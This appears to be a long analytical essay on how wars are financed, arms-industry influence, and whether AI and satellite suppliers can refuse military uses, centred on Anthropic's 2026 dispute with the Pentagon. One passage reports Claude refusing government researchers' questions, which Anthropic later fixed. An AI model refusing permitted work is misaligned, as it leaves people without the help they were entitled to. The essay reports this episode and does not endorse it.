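*Borrowing Support for War* (Flores-Macías and Kreps, 2017) tested Kant's idea that people hesitate when they must pay for a war. Its experiments in the United States and the United Kingdom compared support for a war funded by taxes with support for one funded by borrowing. Support was around 15 per cent lower with taxes, according to Peace Science Digest's *War Finance Methods and Public Support for War*. The gap appeared in both countries, across party lines and for different types of conflict. It arose because people expected the tax to cost them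 money personally.

A fall of that size matters most when opinion is closely divided. It would cut support of 55 per cent to about 47 per cent, but a war with 70 per cent support would keep a majority of roughly 60 per cent. Governments also don't usually present the choice so clearly. They can argue that an attack leaves no alternative, or announce the tax after the fighting has started. A survey about a proposed war is therefore probably better evidence of how taxes affect public consent than of how they affect the decision to fight.

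Leaders have good reason to avoid the test. Texas National Security Review's *How Are America's Wars Financed?* recounts Kreps's explanation, in her book *Taxing Wars*, that the United States has mostly borrowed for its wars since 1945. President Lyndon Johnson put off a tax for Vietnam until 1968, when Congress agreed to a 10 per cent income tax surcharge. President George W. Bush cut taxes while the country fought in Afghanistan and Iraq. Korea was an exception. Truman and Congress raised taxes sharply in 1950 and 1951 and paid for most of that war as it went along, but the fighting still lasted three years.

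Party politics affects how a government pays for a war. Flores-Macías and Kreps (2013), in *Political Parties at War*, examined American war taxes between 1789 and 2010 and found that the parties' usual disagreements about taxation explained much of the choice. War taxes fall on some groups more than others and can outlast the war, so each party tries to protect its own supporters. A government may therefore borrow because it dislikes taxes rather than to hide the cost of a war, but borrowing makes the cost less visible either way.

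Debt may also encourage preparation for war. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How debt finance leads to war and defense spending*, Matthew DiGiuseppe discussed his research linking better government credit to higher military spending. A government that can borrow easily faces less pressure to choose between weapons and services that voters want.

### Paying for the Iran war

The United States has paid for the Iran war without a war tax. The Pentagon's estimate of the war's cost had reached $48.3 billion by 13 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Iran war costs surpass $48 bil. as lawmakers demand unreleased estimates* (2026). That is about $360 per American household.

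| Costs counted up to | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | About $25 billion | Pentagon |
| Mid-May | $29 billion | Pentagon |
| 1 August | About $38 billion | Congressional Budget Office |
| Mid-October | $47.1 billion | Pentagon |
| 13 November | $48.3 billion | Pentagon |

None of the last three figures includes repairs to American bases, which outside estimates put at $5 billion to $15 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *US Iran war costs reach $48.3B, excluding damaged base repairs*. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on public finance, also left out borrowing costs. These could add tens of billions of dollars, according to *Iran war cost hits $38 billion, forecast to rise $3 billion* (Bogage, 2026).

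Munitions are the largest part of the bill, at nearly $30 billion in one October breakdown. Congress had paid for those missiles and interceptors in earlier years, so Trump could fire them in 2026 without asking for new money. The armed forces need new money later, when they want to replace what they have used, long after the decision to fight. CBO thought replacing the American stock could take five years.

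For daily operations the Pentagon has relied on its ordinary budget, about $1 trillion for the 2026 financial year. Neither that budget nor the president's proposal for 2027 included money for this war, as CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* (2026) noted in the summer. Pentagon leaders warned that they might run short of operating money and have to cut training, according to Hindustan Times' *Pentagon Tells Lawmakers It Needs $80 Billion for Iran War* (2026). The temporary funding bill that the House passed around the start of September did not provide the extra tens of billions the Pentagon wanted (Gould, *Officer Ousters, a Cash Crunch and Iran Attacks*, 2026), yet the war went on. The president can move some money within the Pentagon, which is why Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, doubts that a funding limit would be enough on its own, according to Hindustan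 Times' *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations* (2026).

The administration's requests for more money have shrunk. It first sought $200 billion, then in June asked for $87.6 billion, including $67 billion for the Defense Department's war-related needs. In July the House adopted a $95 billion plan for the war and other priorities by 216 votes to 214. ABC7 Los Angeles' *House Republicans adopt $95 billion package for the Iran war* (2026) reported that the lack of spending cuts to offset the cost worried some conservatives. The plan then stalled in the Senate, according to CBS News' *Iran War could cost $2 billion per month, Congressional Budget Office estimates*. By early December the administration was seeking nearly $70 billion.

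Whatever Congress approves will probably add to the debt. *How Will Congress Fund a $300 Billion War With Iran?* (2026), a commentary in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, calculated that the original $200 billion request would have cost another $87 billion in interest over ten years. It cites research by Dominik Lett of the Cato Institute, who found that Congress had passed $12.5 trillion of emergency spending since 1991 and offset almost none of it. The commentary argues that finding savings elsewhere would force members to ask whether each dollar was necessary. This is a modern version of Kant's objection to war debt. However, the cuts would fall on people who use public services, and they may not be the people who support the war.

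No lender can stop this war. Total US public debt passed $40 trillion in August, and the war's direct cost is about 0.12 per cent of that. People who buy Treasury bonds lend to the whole government, so they cannot refuse to pay for one war while still paying for pensions. They could demand higher interest if they lost confidence. A rise of a tenth of a percentage point on the whole debt would eventually cost about $40 billion a year, nearly as much as the war has cost so far. But investors would be reacting to all of the government's borrowing, and a president would have little reason to connect the higher rates with Iran.

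Debt hid only part of the war's cost, because Americans also paid through higher prices. The war disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, energy prices rose, and CBO expected the war to increase inflation by 0.5 per cent in the first three months of 2027. Higher prices take money from households as a tax does, but nobody has to vote for them. Voters felt them fairly quickly but could not respond until the November elections, eight months into the war, when its economic effects contributed to the Republicans' heavy losses.

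### The Nye Committee and the merchants of death

After the First World War many Americans believed that arms makers and bankers had brought the country into it. In 1934 the Senate set up a committee under Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota, to investigate the munitions industry. The best-selling book *Merchants of Death* came out the same year. The committee held 93 hearings over about 18 months and questioned more than 200 witnesses, including J.P. Morgan Jr. and members of the du Pont family, whose company had supplied much of the Allies' explosive powder.

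The committee found that arms companies had bribed foreign officials, sold to both sides in regional disputes and lobbied against arms control. Shipbuilders had apparently colluded on bids for the US Navy. The committee also documented how closely American business had become tied to the Allies before 1917.

The Nye committee did not find that arms makers had caused the war. Its report accepted that the evidence did not show wars starting solely because of munitions makers, and that wars rarely have a single cause. The committee still thought it dangerous to leave such companies free to "goad and frighten nations into military activity". Four of its seven members wanted the government to take over much of the industry, and the other three preferred strict regulation. The inquiry ended in 1936, after Nye accused Wilson of misleading Congress about the Allies' secret treaties and angry Democrats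 blocked further funds.

Congress had meanwhile passed the Neutrality Acts, which banned arms sales to countries at war and, from 1936, most loans to them. These laws were a rare attempt to keep a country out of war by removing the financial interests that might draw it in. But Congress relaxed the arms ban in 1939. In March 1941, months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, it approved Lend-Lease for reasons that had little to do with private profit, and the government itself supplied Britain.

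### The military-industrial complex

Before the Second World War the United States had mostly disbanded its large forces after each war. By the time Eisenhower gave his farewell address on 17 January 1961, it had a permanent arms industry, and three and a half million people worked directly in the defence establishment. He considered the industry necessary but warned against the "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" of the military-industrial complex, his term for the combination of a huge military and a large arms industry. He feared that it would distort public policy and endanger democratic government, but he did not accuse contractors of starting wars.

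In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that the heads of the largest corporations, senior military officers and top political leaders made the country's most important decisions. His examples included the atomic bombing of Japan and American entry into the Korean War. He wrote that these people shared backgrounds and interests and moved between jobs in business, the military and government. He thought Congress dealt with matters of middling importance.

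Mills was right that very few people took those decisions, but corporate leaders are harder to find among them. Truman and a small group of officials and officers decided to intervene in Korea, although some senior officials of that period had come from banks and law firms. The political scientist Robert Dahl set a stricter test in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958). To show that a group rules, he argued, a researcher has to find decisions on which its preferences differed from other people's, and show that it regularly won. Showing that leaders shared schools and careers is not enough. The cases collected by Kirshner suggest that one part of the corporate world often failed to get its way on war.

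#### Money for weapons

Research on contractors' influence mostly concerns contracts and budgets, where the evidence is reasonably good. Eitan Goldman, Jörg Rocholl and Jongil So found in *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (2013) that after Republicans won both houses of Congress in the 1994 elections, companies with Republican-connected directors gained government contracts relative to companies connected to Democrats. Voters caused the change in power, so the companies' own merits are unlikely to explain the difference. The study covered procurement of all kinds. On defence in particular, Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser found in *The Value of the Revolving Door* (2014) that a company's share price tended to rise when a former employee received a senior post at the Pentagon, evidently because investors expected the company to benefit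 from the connection.

Local jobs also matter, though researchers disagree about how much. Rebecca Thorpe, in *The American Warfare State* (2014), found that members of Congress whose districts depend heavily on defence work tend to support higher military spending. James Lindsay's study of votes on nuclear weapons programmes, *Parochialism, Policy, and Constituency Constraints* (1990), found that members' general views on defence explained their votes much better than local contracts did. Members' views and local interests can be hard to separate, because a district full of shipyards may also elect people who favour a large navy. Contractors can also lose despite having suppliers across the country. The F-22 fighter had suppliers in more than 40 states, but in July 2009 the Senate voted 58 to 40 against buying more, after Obama threatened a veto.

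#### Votes for war

If defence jobs also decided votes on war, members from military states should have supported the Iran war regardless of party, but some opposed it. Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia opposes the war, although his state is among the most dependent on defence spending. The three Republican senators who voted to end the war in November include Susan Collins of Maine, which has a major naval shipyard, and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, which has several large bases. This test is rough, since party loyalty could hide a smaller effect of jobs, but it does not support the charge.

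Arms makers can also gain more from fear of a war than from most actual wars. CBO estimated that replacing the munitions used against Iran up to 1 August would cost $21.7 billion, which means years of orders for missile companies. But a 5 per cent rise in the annual defence budget would add about $50 billion every year without any fighting. War is also riskier for arms makers, because one that goes badly may turn voters against military spending.

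The Democrats offered munitions money in return for limits on the Iran war. A missile maker would get its orders under that deal even if the war stopped, so the offer separates the interest in arms sales from the interest in war unusually clearly. Jewish Insider's *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems to limit scope* (2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, called the proposed limits "a fiction" because the administration classifies its actions as defensive. His party's priority was the munitions money.

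Some industry figures have campaigned for particular wars. Bruce Jackson, who had recently left a senior post at Lockheed Martin, chaired the Committee for the Liberation of Iraq, a pressure group formed in late 2002. By then the Bush administration had been planning the invasion for months. The campaign may have helped win support for the invasion, but it came too late to have caused the decision to invade.

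The arms industry's indirect effect on war is probably larger than its direct effect. Thorpe argues that a large permanent military lets presidents act without first asking Congress for the means, and the Iran war fits her argument. Legislators who buy missiles for jobs or deterrence also make it easier for a later president to go to war without asking Congress. That gives presidents more control in practice over whether to use force, even if no contractor wants a war and nobody in Congress is thinking about one at the time.

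### Governments and venture funds as lenders

Governments have recently begun lending for rearmament on a large scale. Under Security Action for Europe (SAFE), which EU governments approved in May 2025, the European Commission can raise up to €150 billion and lend it to member states for defence purchases. Borrowers have up to 45 years to repay, and need not repay any principal for the first ten. Poland received the largest provisional allocation, €43.7 billion. The arrangement resembles the borrowing Kant described, because today's governments get the weapons while taxpayers who are not yet old enough to vote will repay much of the debt.

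SAFE loans come with conditions on what a country buys. In general, parts from outside the EU and its close partners may make up no more than 35 per cent of a product's cost. The Commission could delay a country's preparations by refusing a loan for air defence, but the conditions give it no say in when a government uses the missiles once it has them. EU treaty law also bars the Union from paying for military operations out of its ordinary budget.

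The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, created in 2022, lends to companies instead of governments. It supports industries that the armed forces depend on and that private lenders consider too risky or too slow to pay. In 2025 it agreed to lend $150 million to MP Materials, which mines and processes rare-earth metals for magnets, and Congress that year provided funds meant to support up to $100 billion in loans and guarantees. As part of the Pentagon, the office is not independent of the president, so it could not restrain a president who wanted war. But its loans could make a long war easier to sustain by removing shortages of materials.

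Venture capital has grown alongside state lending. Venture funds buy shares in young companies and hope to sell them at a large profit, usually within about ten years. In June 2025 Anduril, an American maker of drones and military software, raised $2.5 billion at a valuation of $30.5 billion, about 30 times its 2024 revenue. Helsing, a German company that makes military AI and drones, raised €600 million the same month. Investors who pay such prices need defence orders to grow very quickly.

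These investors differ from the bankers in Kirshner's study. A large bank lends across the whole economy, so it loses money when war disrupts the economy, while a fund that owns mainly defence companies may gain. In Jackson and Morelli's terms, the fund would have a high political bias if it made the decision to go to war, but it doesn't make that decision. Like older contractors, it can get most of what it wants from larger budgets, and a product with a combat record sells better no matter where the combat took place.

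A venture fund that refused to invest would also do little to prevent a war. Other investors could take its place, or the Pentagon could pay for development itself, and weapons already in service would keep working. A state-backed lender has more power to delay rearmament when a poorer country has no other source of cheap credit. Neither the fund nor the lender can take back a missile after delivery. A company that runs AI models on its own servers keeps more control over its product, because the armed forces need its cooperation every day.

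## Can a technology company refuse or cut off a war?

Unlike an arms maker, a company that supplies satellite links, cloud computing or AI can keep some control after the sale, because the customer relies on equipment the company owns or on new versions only the company can make. How much control it keeps depends mainly on where the product runs.

| Product | Where it runs | What the supplier can do after the sale |
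|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | In the army's hands | Refuse to sell more |
| Satellite link | The company's satellites | Cut off a user or an area, or limit what the link can carry |
| Cloud computing | The company's data centres | Close an account or withdraw a service |
| AI model used over a network | The company's servers | Block requests, change the model or close the account |
| AI model installed for the military | Systems the armed forces control | Refuse to supply the next version, or build new limits into it |
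| Open-weight model, which anyone may download | The user's own computers | Nothing to a copy the user already has |

A company's refusal is also less likely to stop an operation when the government has other suppliers. If only one company sells a satellite link that the operation needs, that company can block it alone, but if any of four companies could supply the AI, all four have to refuse. If each independently has an even chance of refusing, the government is left without a supplier in only one case out of 16.

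### The companies behind AI

*Architectures of AI* (Hammond-Errey, 2026) argues that most states are losing some of their freedom to decide on war because they depend on a handful of technology companies. It examines AI's need for data, computing power, connectivity, energy and skilled workers. By one estimate it cites, Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70 per cent of the world market for cloud infrastructure. Undersea cables carry up to 99 per cent of internet traffic, and large technology companies increasingly build their own. Even independent AI developers mostly rent computing power from the same firms.

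She describes three ways in which a company could affect a government's decision to use force:

- **Coercion.** The company withdraws a service the state relies on, or threatens to.
- **Influence.** The company shapes policy through its access to officials, or public opinion through the platforms it runs.
- **Incentive.** The company offers something that makes one course of action more attractive.

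A government can ignore a company's advice and turn down its offers, so only coercion could give a company control over the decision to go to war. After Russia's invasion, at least 18 American technology companies offered Ukraine services, often for free. Such offers could encourage a government to fight, but Ukraine was already fighting.

Hammond-Errey identifies no case in which a company decided whether a state went to war. Her examples mostly concern wars already under way, and she notes that researchers have rarely studied how governments outside the United States decide to go to war. Her evidence on public opinion is also weak. She cites a 2014 finding that 97 per cent of Russians did not blame Russian-backed separatists for shooting down the airliner MH17, but she attributes this to state control of the Russian media, so it is little evidence of what a private platform can do.

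She is more persuasive about conflicts of interest. American technology companies have large investments in China, which could affect what they would do for Taiwan in a crisis. Such a company resembles Kirshner's bankers, who want peace because war would damage their business. Its reluctance could discourage a reckless war or leave a state under attack without help.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Ukraine's digital minister asked Musk for it two days after Russia invaded in February 2022, and the first terminals arrived within days. Western governments paid for many of the terminals, and SpaceX paid for much of the internet service. The Ukrainian army soon depended on Starlink to coordinate its units. In October 2022 Musk said that SpaceX could not keep paying indefinitely, but he changed his mind the next day.

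In the best-known refusal, in September 2022, Elon Musk turned down a request from Ukrainian officials to extend Starlink coverage as far as Sevastopol, the Crimean port where the Russian fleet was based. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war, and later added that he would have obeyed an order from the US president to turn the service on. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the Crimean coast as Ukrainian sea drones approached the fleet. Isaacson withdrew this account within days of publication, because Starlink had not been working there.

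Reuters separately reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a cut in Starlink coverage during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in late September 2022, including in parts of the Kherson region, and that troops there lost their connections. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, openly acknowledged in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to stop Ukrainian forces from using Starlink to control drones.

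In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink in Ukraine, which Hammond-Errey calls a more traditional arrangement. The US government became a paying customer with some say over the service, which now depended less on Musk's goodwill. The Pentagon did not publish the full terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether SpaceX could still refuse to cover a particular area.

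None of these decisions determined whether Ukraine was at war, because Russia had already invaded. But Musk's refusal over Crimea blocked one use of his network, and he held no public office at the time.

### How companies relaxed their own rules

In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google let its contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors.

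Erskine and Miller describe how the industry's restrictions later gave way:

- In January 2024 OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses, though it still prohibited the development or use of weapons.
- In November 2024 Anthropic made its Claude models available to US defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Amazon.
- That month Meta also opened its Llama models to US national-security agencies. Its published policy continued to prohibit military use. Scale AI, one of its partners, adapted Llama for tasks such as planning military operations.
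- In December 2024 OpenAI formed a partnership with Anduril to work on air defence.
- In February 2025 Google removed its 2018 promises on weapons and surveillance.

A company can drop restrictions it wrote itself, and it has a reason to do so if a competitor is willing to sell. By 2026 Anthropic's remaining limits were unusual enough to cause a public break with the US government.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

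Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude built for national-security work, and that July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules allowed military customers to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

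In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In February 2026 the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that worked without human involvement, the local radio station WFMD reported. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed mainly about who had the right to rule those uses out.

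#### The ultimatum and the ban

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep dangerous suppliers out of sensitive systems. Or he might force it to serve without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Lin pointed out that using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, whereas the designation treated it as a threat.

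Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Amodei told his staff that the agreement's safeguards were "safety theater", according to a leaked memo.

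The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. The quarrel did not stop the attack, and the phase-out period let the Pentagon keep using Claude as the war began.

#### Whether Anthropic had a veto

Hegseth based his accusation of a veto partly on a question an Anthropic executive had asked another supplier about Claude's use in one operation. The Pentagon took the question as a sign that the company might object. Media accounts in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and the Pentagon did not cite any attempt by the company to stop the operation.

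The negotiations offer better support for the charge. Emil Michael, who led them for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested a system of exceptions at a meeting in December 2025. The department would have had to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its two red lines. If Michael's account is right, that would have given Anthropic a true veto over those uses during an operation, though not over the decision to go to war.

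Anthropic had much less control over the software itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not view the department's requests to Claude, or alter or shut down a model once it was installed. The two limits were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. An installed copy of Claude Gov was therefore more like a delivered artillery shell than a Starlink connection, which the supplier can cut off. But Anthropic trained each new version and could have trained it to refuse certain work. The Pentagon tests new models before using them, which should catch many such refusals but perhaps not all.

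#### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts.

| | Defence procurement law (Section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
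| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but not that it could try to cut a critic off from other customers.

The appeals court had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed one company's financial losses against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

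The D.C. Circuit's September ruling depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The law covers the risk that a supplier will manipulate a product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse tasks. He did not doubt that the company meant well, but thought its motives were irrelevant. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. The researchers had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after installation, but the court ruled that training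 the model and possibly supplying updates was enough, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law treated a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority's reading could apply far beyond Anthropic, because other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. Frazier criticises the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described narrower threats.

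The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling does not cover the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

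### Should a supplier have a say?

The America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's policies, sides with the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It argues that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. It adds that a supplier's power to withhold or alter technology creates a risk even if the supplier means no harm. A commander who plans an operation around a tool needs to know that it will work.

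The argument against letting companies make these decisions is strongest when a company can intervene during the fighting. A supplier may know little about the operation, and its owner may have business interests in the enemy's country. People who welcome a company's refusal to help with surveillance might object if the same company refused to help defend an ally. Whether or not Musk's decision over Crimea was wise, Ukrainians had no way to hold him responsible for it.

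Limits that a company states before it sells are easier to defend, because the government can read them and buy elsewhere. Developers may also know better than their customers where a model fails, as Amodei argued about autonomous weapons. "All lawful uses" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds when executive-branch lawyers decide what is lawful, as they did for the attacks on Venezuela and Iran. If Congress does not object and the courts do not intervene, a supplier may be one of the few outsiders able to refuse.

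Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians have urged the court to rehear Anthropic's case (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If so, the ruling would weaken even a company's ordinary freedom not to sell.

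But a supplier's refusal is a poor substitute for a legislature's. It depends on the views of a few executives, which can shift quickly, as the changes at Google and OpenAI show. It also usually covers only particular uses of a product, whereas a parliament can refuse the whole war. A reasonable rule is that a company may set its terms openly in advance, but should not approve or block individual operations once its customer depends on it. By that standard, Anthropic's two written limits were legitimate, and the telephone exceptions that Michael described would have been much harder to justify.

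### Compulsion, substitution and ownership

If a company refuses, a government can force it to cooperate, find another supplier or take over the capability itself. The US government has threatened or used the first two options against Anthropic.

The government's power to compel companies has legal limits even in wartime. In 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The Defense Production Act gives a president a stronger legal basis for ordering a company to fill defence contracts first. It is less clear whether the Act could force an AI developer to retrain a model or give up a term in its contract. Good research is also harder to compel than steel deliveries, because the government may not be able to tell whether reluctant engineers are doing their best.

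Switching suppliers worked faster. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and the OpenAI agreement followed within days. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The unit reportedly moved the recordings within days, well before Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud and AI services in late September.

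Replacing a supplier still takes time, and the substitute may be worse. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude. Michael was still negotiating with Anthropic on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated it a risk, and wrote that the two sides were "very close". In April, news reports said the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. A supplier therefore has the most power in the first weeks after it refuses, and more if its product is clearly the best.

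Ownership takes the longest to arrange, but it leaves no outside supplier that could refuse. In 1914 the British government bought a majority of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company to secure fuel for its navy. A state could do something similar with AI by training its own models, buying an AI company or installing open-weight models on its own computers, but it would still depend on chipmakers.

In the long run, a powerful government will probably prevail by one of these means, most often by replacing the supplier. Its suppliers may also learn from the dispute not to object. That would give the executive more control over military AI, unless a legislature used the same laws and budgets to set its own limits.

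### Why smaller states have fewer answers

A small state usually has no legal power over an American company's head office, and may not be an important enough customer to bargain with the company. Such a state also has little computing power of its own. By a 2022 count of leading supercomputers that Hammond-Errey cites, Australia had 0.88 per cent of the world's capacity and Britain 1.3 per cent, while the top five countries had 79.1 per cent.

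The supplier's own government may also be able to cut off the service. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's accounts on a US government service that provided satellite images from Maxar, an American company. The same year, according to Hammond-Errey, Microsoft blocked the official email account of Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court itself. A private service can give Washington influence over another state's choices, as Britain's loans did in 1956, and the company may have to comply with Washington even if it wants to keep supplying its foreign customer.

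Hosting the equipment at home gives a government some protection against being cut off by a supplier. In 2024, Australia announced an AU$2 billion partnership with Amazon to store its top-secret military and intelligence data in centres on Australian soil, run by a local Amazon subsidiary. Australia could seize the buildings in an emergency, but it would still need Amazon's engineers, software updates and replacement parts. Hammond-Errey recommends that governments identify what they depend on and pay for public alternatives where they need them. Smaller states could also share the cost of computing centres, or keep open-weight models ready in case a supplier withdraws.

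These measures reduce a state's dependence without ending it, and a government may reasonably accept the remaining risk. Ukraine had no comparable network of its own in February 2022, so refusing Starlink would have left its forces worse off from the start. Dependence also affects a state under attack the most, because it has to use whatever is already working, while a government planning a war can choose when to start and line up other suppliers first.

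## Does AI advice move the decision away from the leaders who sign it?

A government that has secured its supply of AI still has to decide how much to rely on the output. Leaders have always relied on other people's summaries when deciding to go to war. With decision-support systems, those summaries also depend on software and on the engineers who set it up, whom the leader may never meet.

Several governments have promised that humans will make the formal decision, at least for nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on this in November 2024, and US planning guidance that year promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decision. Erskine and Miller warn that software could still supply much of what that human knows. An officer who forwarded a model's assessment without examining it would arguably still satisfy the US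 guidance.

### From a sensor to the leader's desk

Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, describe how an AI system that advises on going to war might work. The system is hypothetical because they knew of governments using AI in these decisions only indirectly, through intelligence. Suppose satellite images show more military trains than usual in a neighbouring state's railway yards. The table traces this information through the system and marks where some of it could be lost.

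| Step | What happens | What could go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites and other sensors record trains, missile launches and gunfire | Anything in a place no sensor covers |
| Sensor models | Software compares the readings with examples that people have labelled | Activity too slight to trigger an alarm, or unlike the examples |
| Text models | Software picks out unusual items in intelligence reports, news and transcripts | Important items that look ordinary |
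| Threat analysis | The system combines both results into one assessment | Doubts, and disagreement between sources |
| Strategy models | Software adds maps, available forces and enemy movements, then suggests ways to use force | Choices outside the question, such as negotiation |
| Briefing | An adviser presents the result | Whatever the adviser leaves out |

An early mistake can grow as it passes from one model to the next. Even if the trains were only carrying troops to an exercise, the strategy models would start from a threat analysis that treats them as a danger. Assaad and Williams also imagine that these models learned from data collected and labelled in civilian settings, presumably in peacetime, so they might misread behaviour in a crisis. And because the models suggest strategies for using force, a leader who reads only their output sees no argument for staying out of a war.

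Assaad and Williams assume that the leader also has human advisers and can ignore the system. This is a strong safeguard if the advisers work from separate evidence. If they have all read the same threat analysis, their agreement with the software adds very little.

### Integrators

Someone has to decide how much unusual activity should trigger an alarm. Suppose a state watches its neighbour for 1,000 weeks, and the neighbour prepares an attack in ten of them. A sensitive setting catches 90 per cent of the preparations but gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other weeks. A strict setting catches 60 per cent and gives a false alarm in 0.5 per cent.

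| Setting | Real preparations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 9 out of 10 | About 50 | 15 per cent |
| Strict | 6 out of 10 | About 5 | 55 per cent |

The sensitive setting gives the leader nearly 60 warnings, and she might start a needless war over a false one, while the strict setting fails to warn her of four real preparations for an attack. The better choice depends on how she weighs a surprise attack against an unnecessary war, which is a political judgement. An engineer may make that judgement months earlier, when nobody has a particular crisis in mind.

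In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) use "integrators" to mean the people who fit an AI system into a government or military organisation, including project managers, systems engineers, lawyers and interface designers. Integrators tell the developers what the organisation needs, connect the software to existing sources and train the people who will use it. Developers often know little about war, and senior officials rarely understand the technical side of AI, so integrators may be the only people who can see how a setting affects a decision.

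This gives integrators some bargaining power, since a government cannot install the system properly without them. Müller and colleagues leave open whether integrators could or should use that power to change a decision. The system's users also outrank the integrators. A minister can overrule an integrator or dismiss an outside consultant, and a junior engineer who notices a problem may keep quiet.

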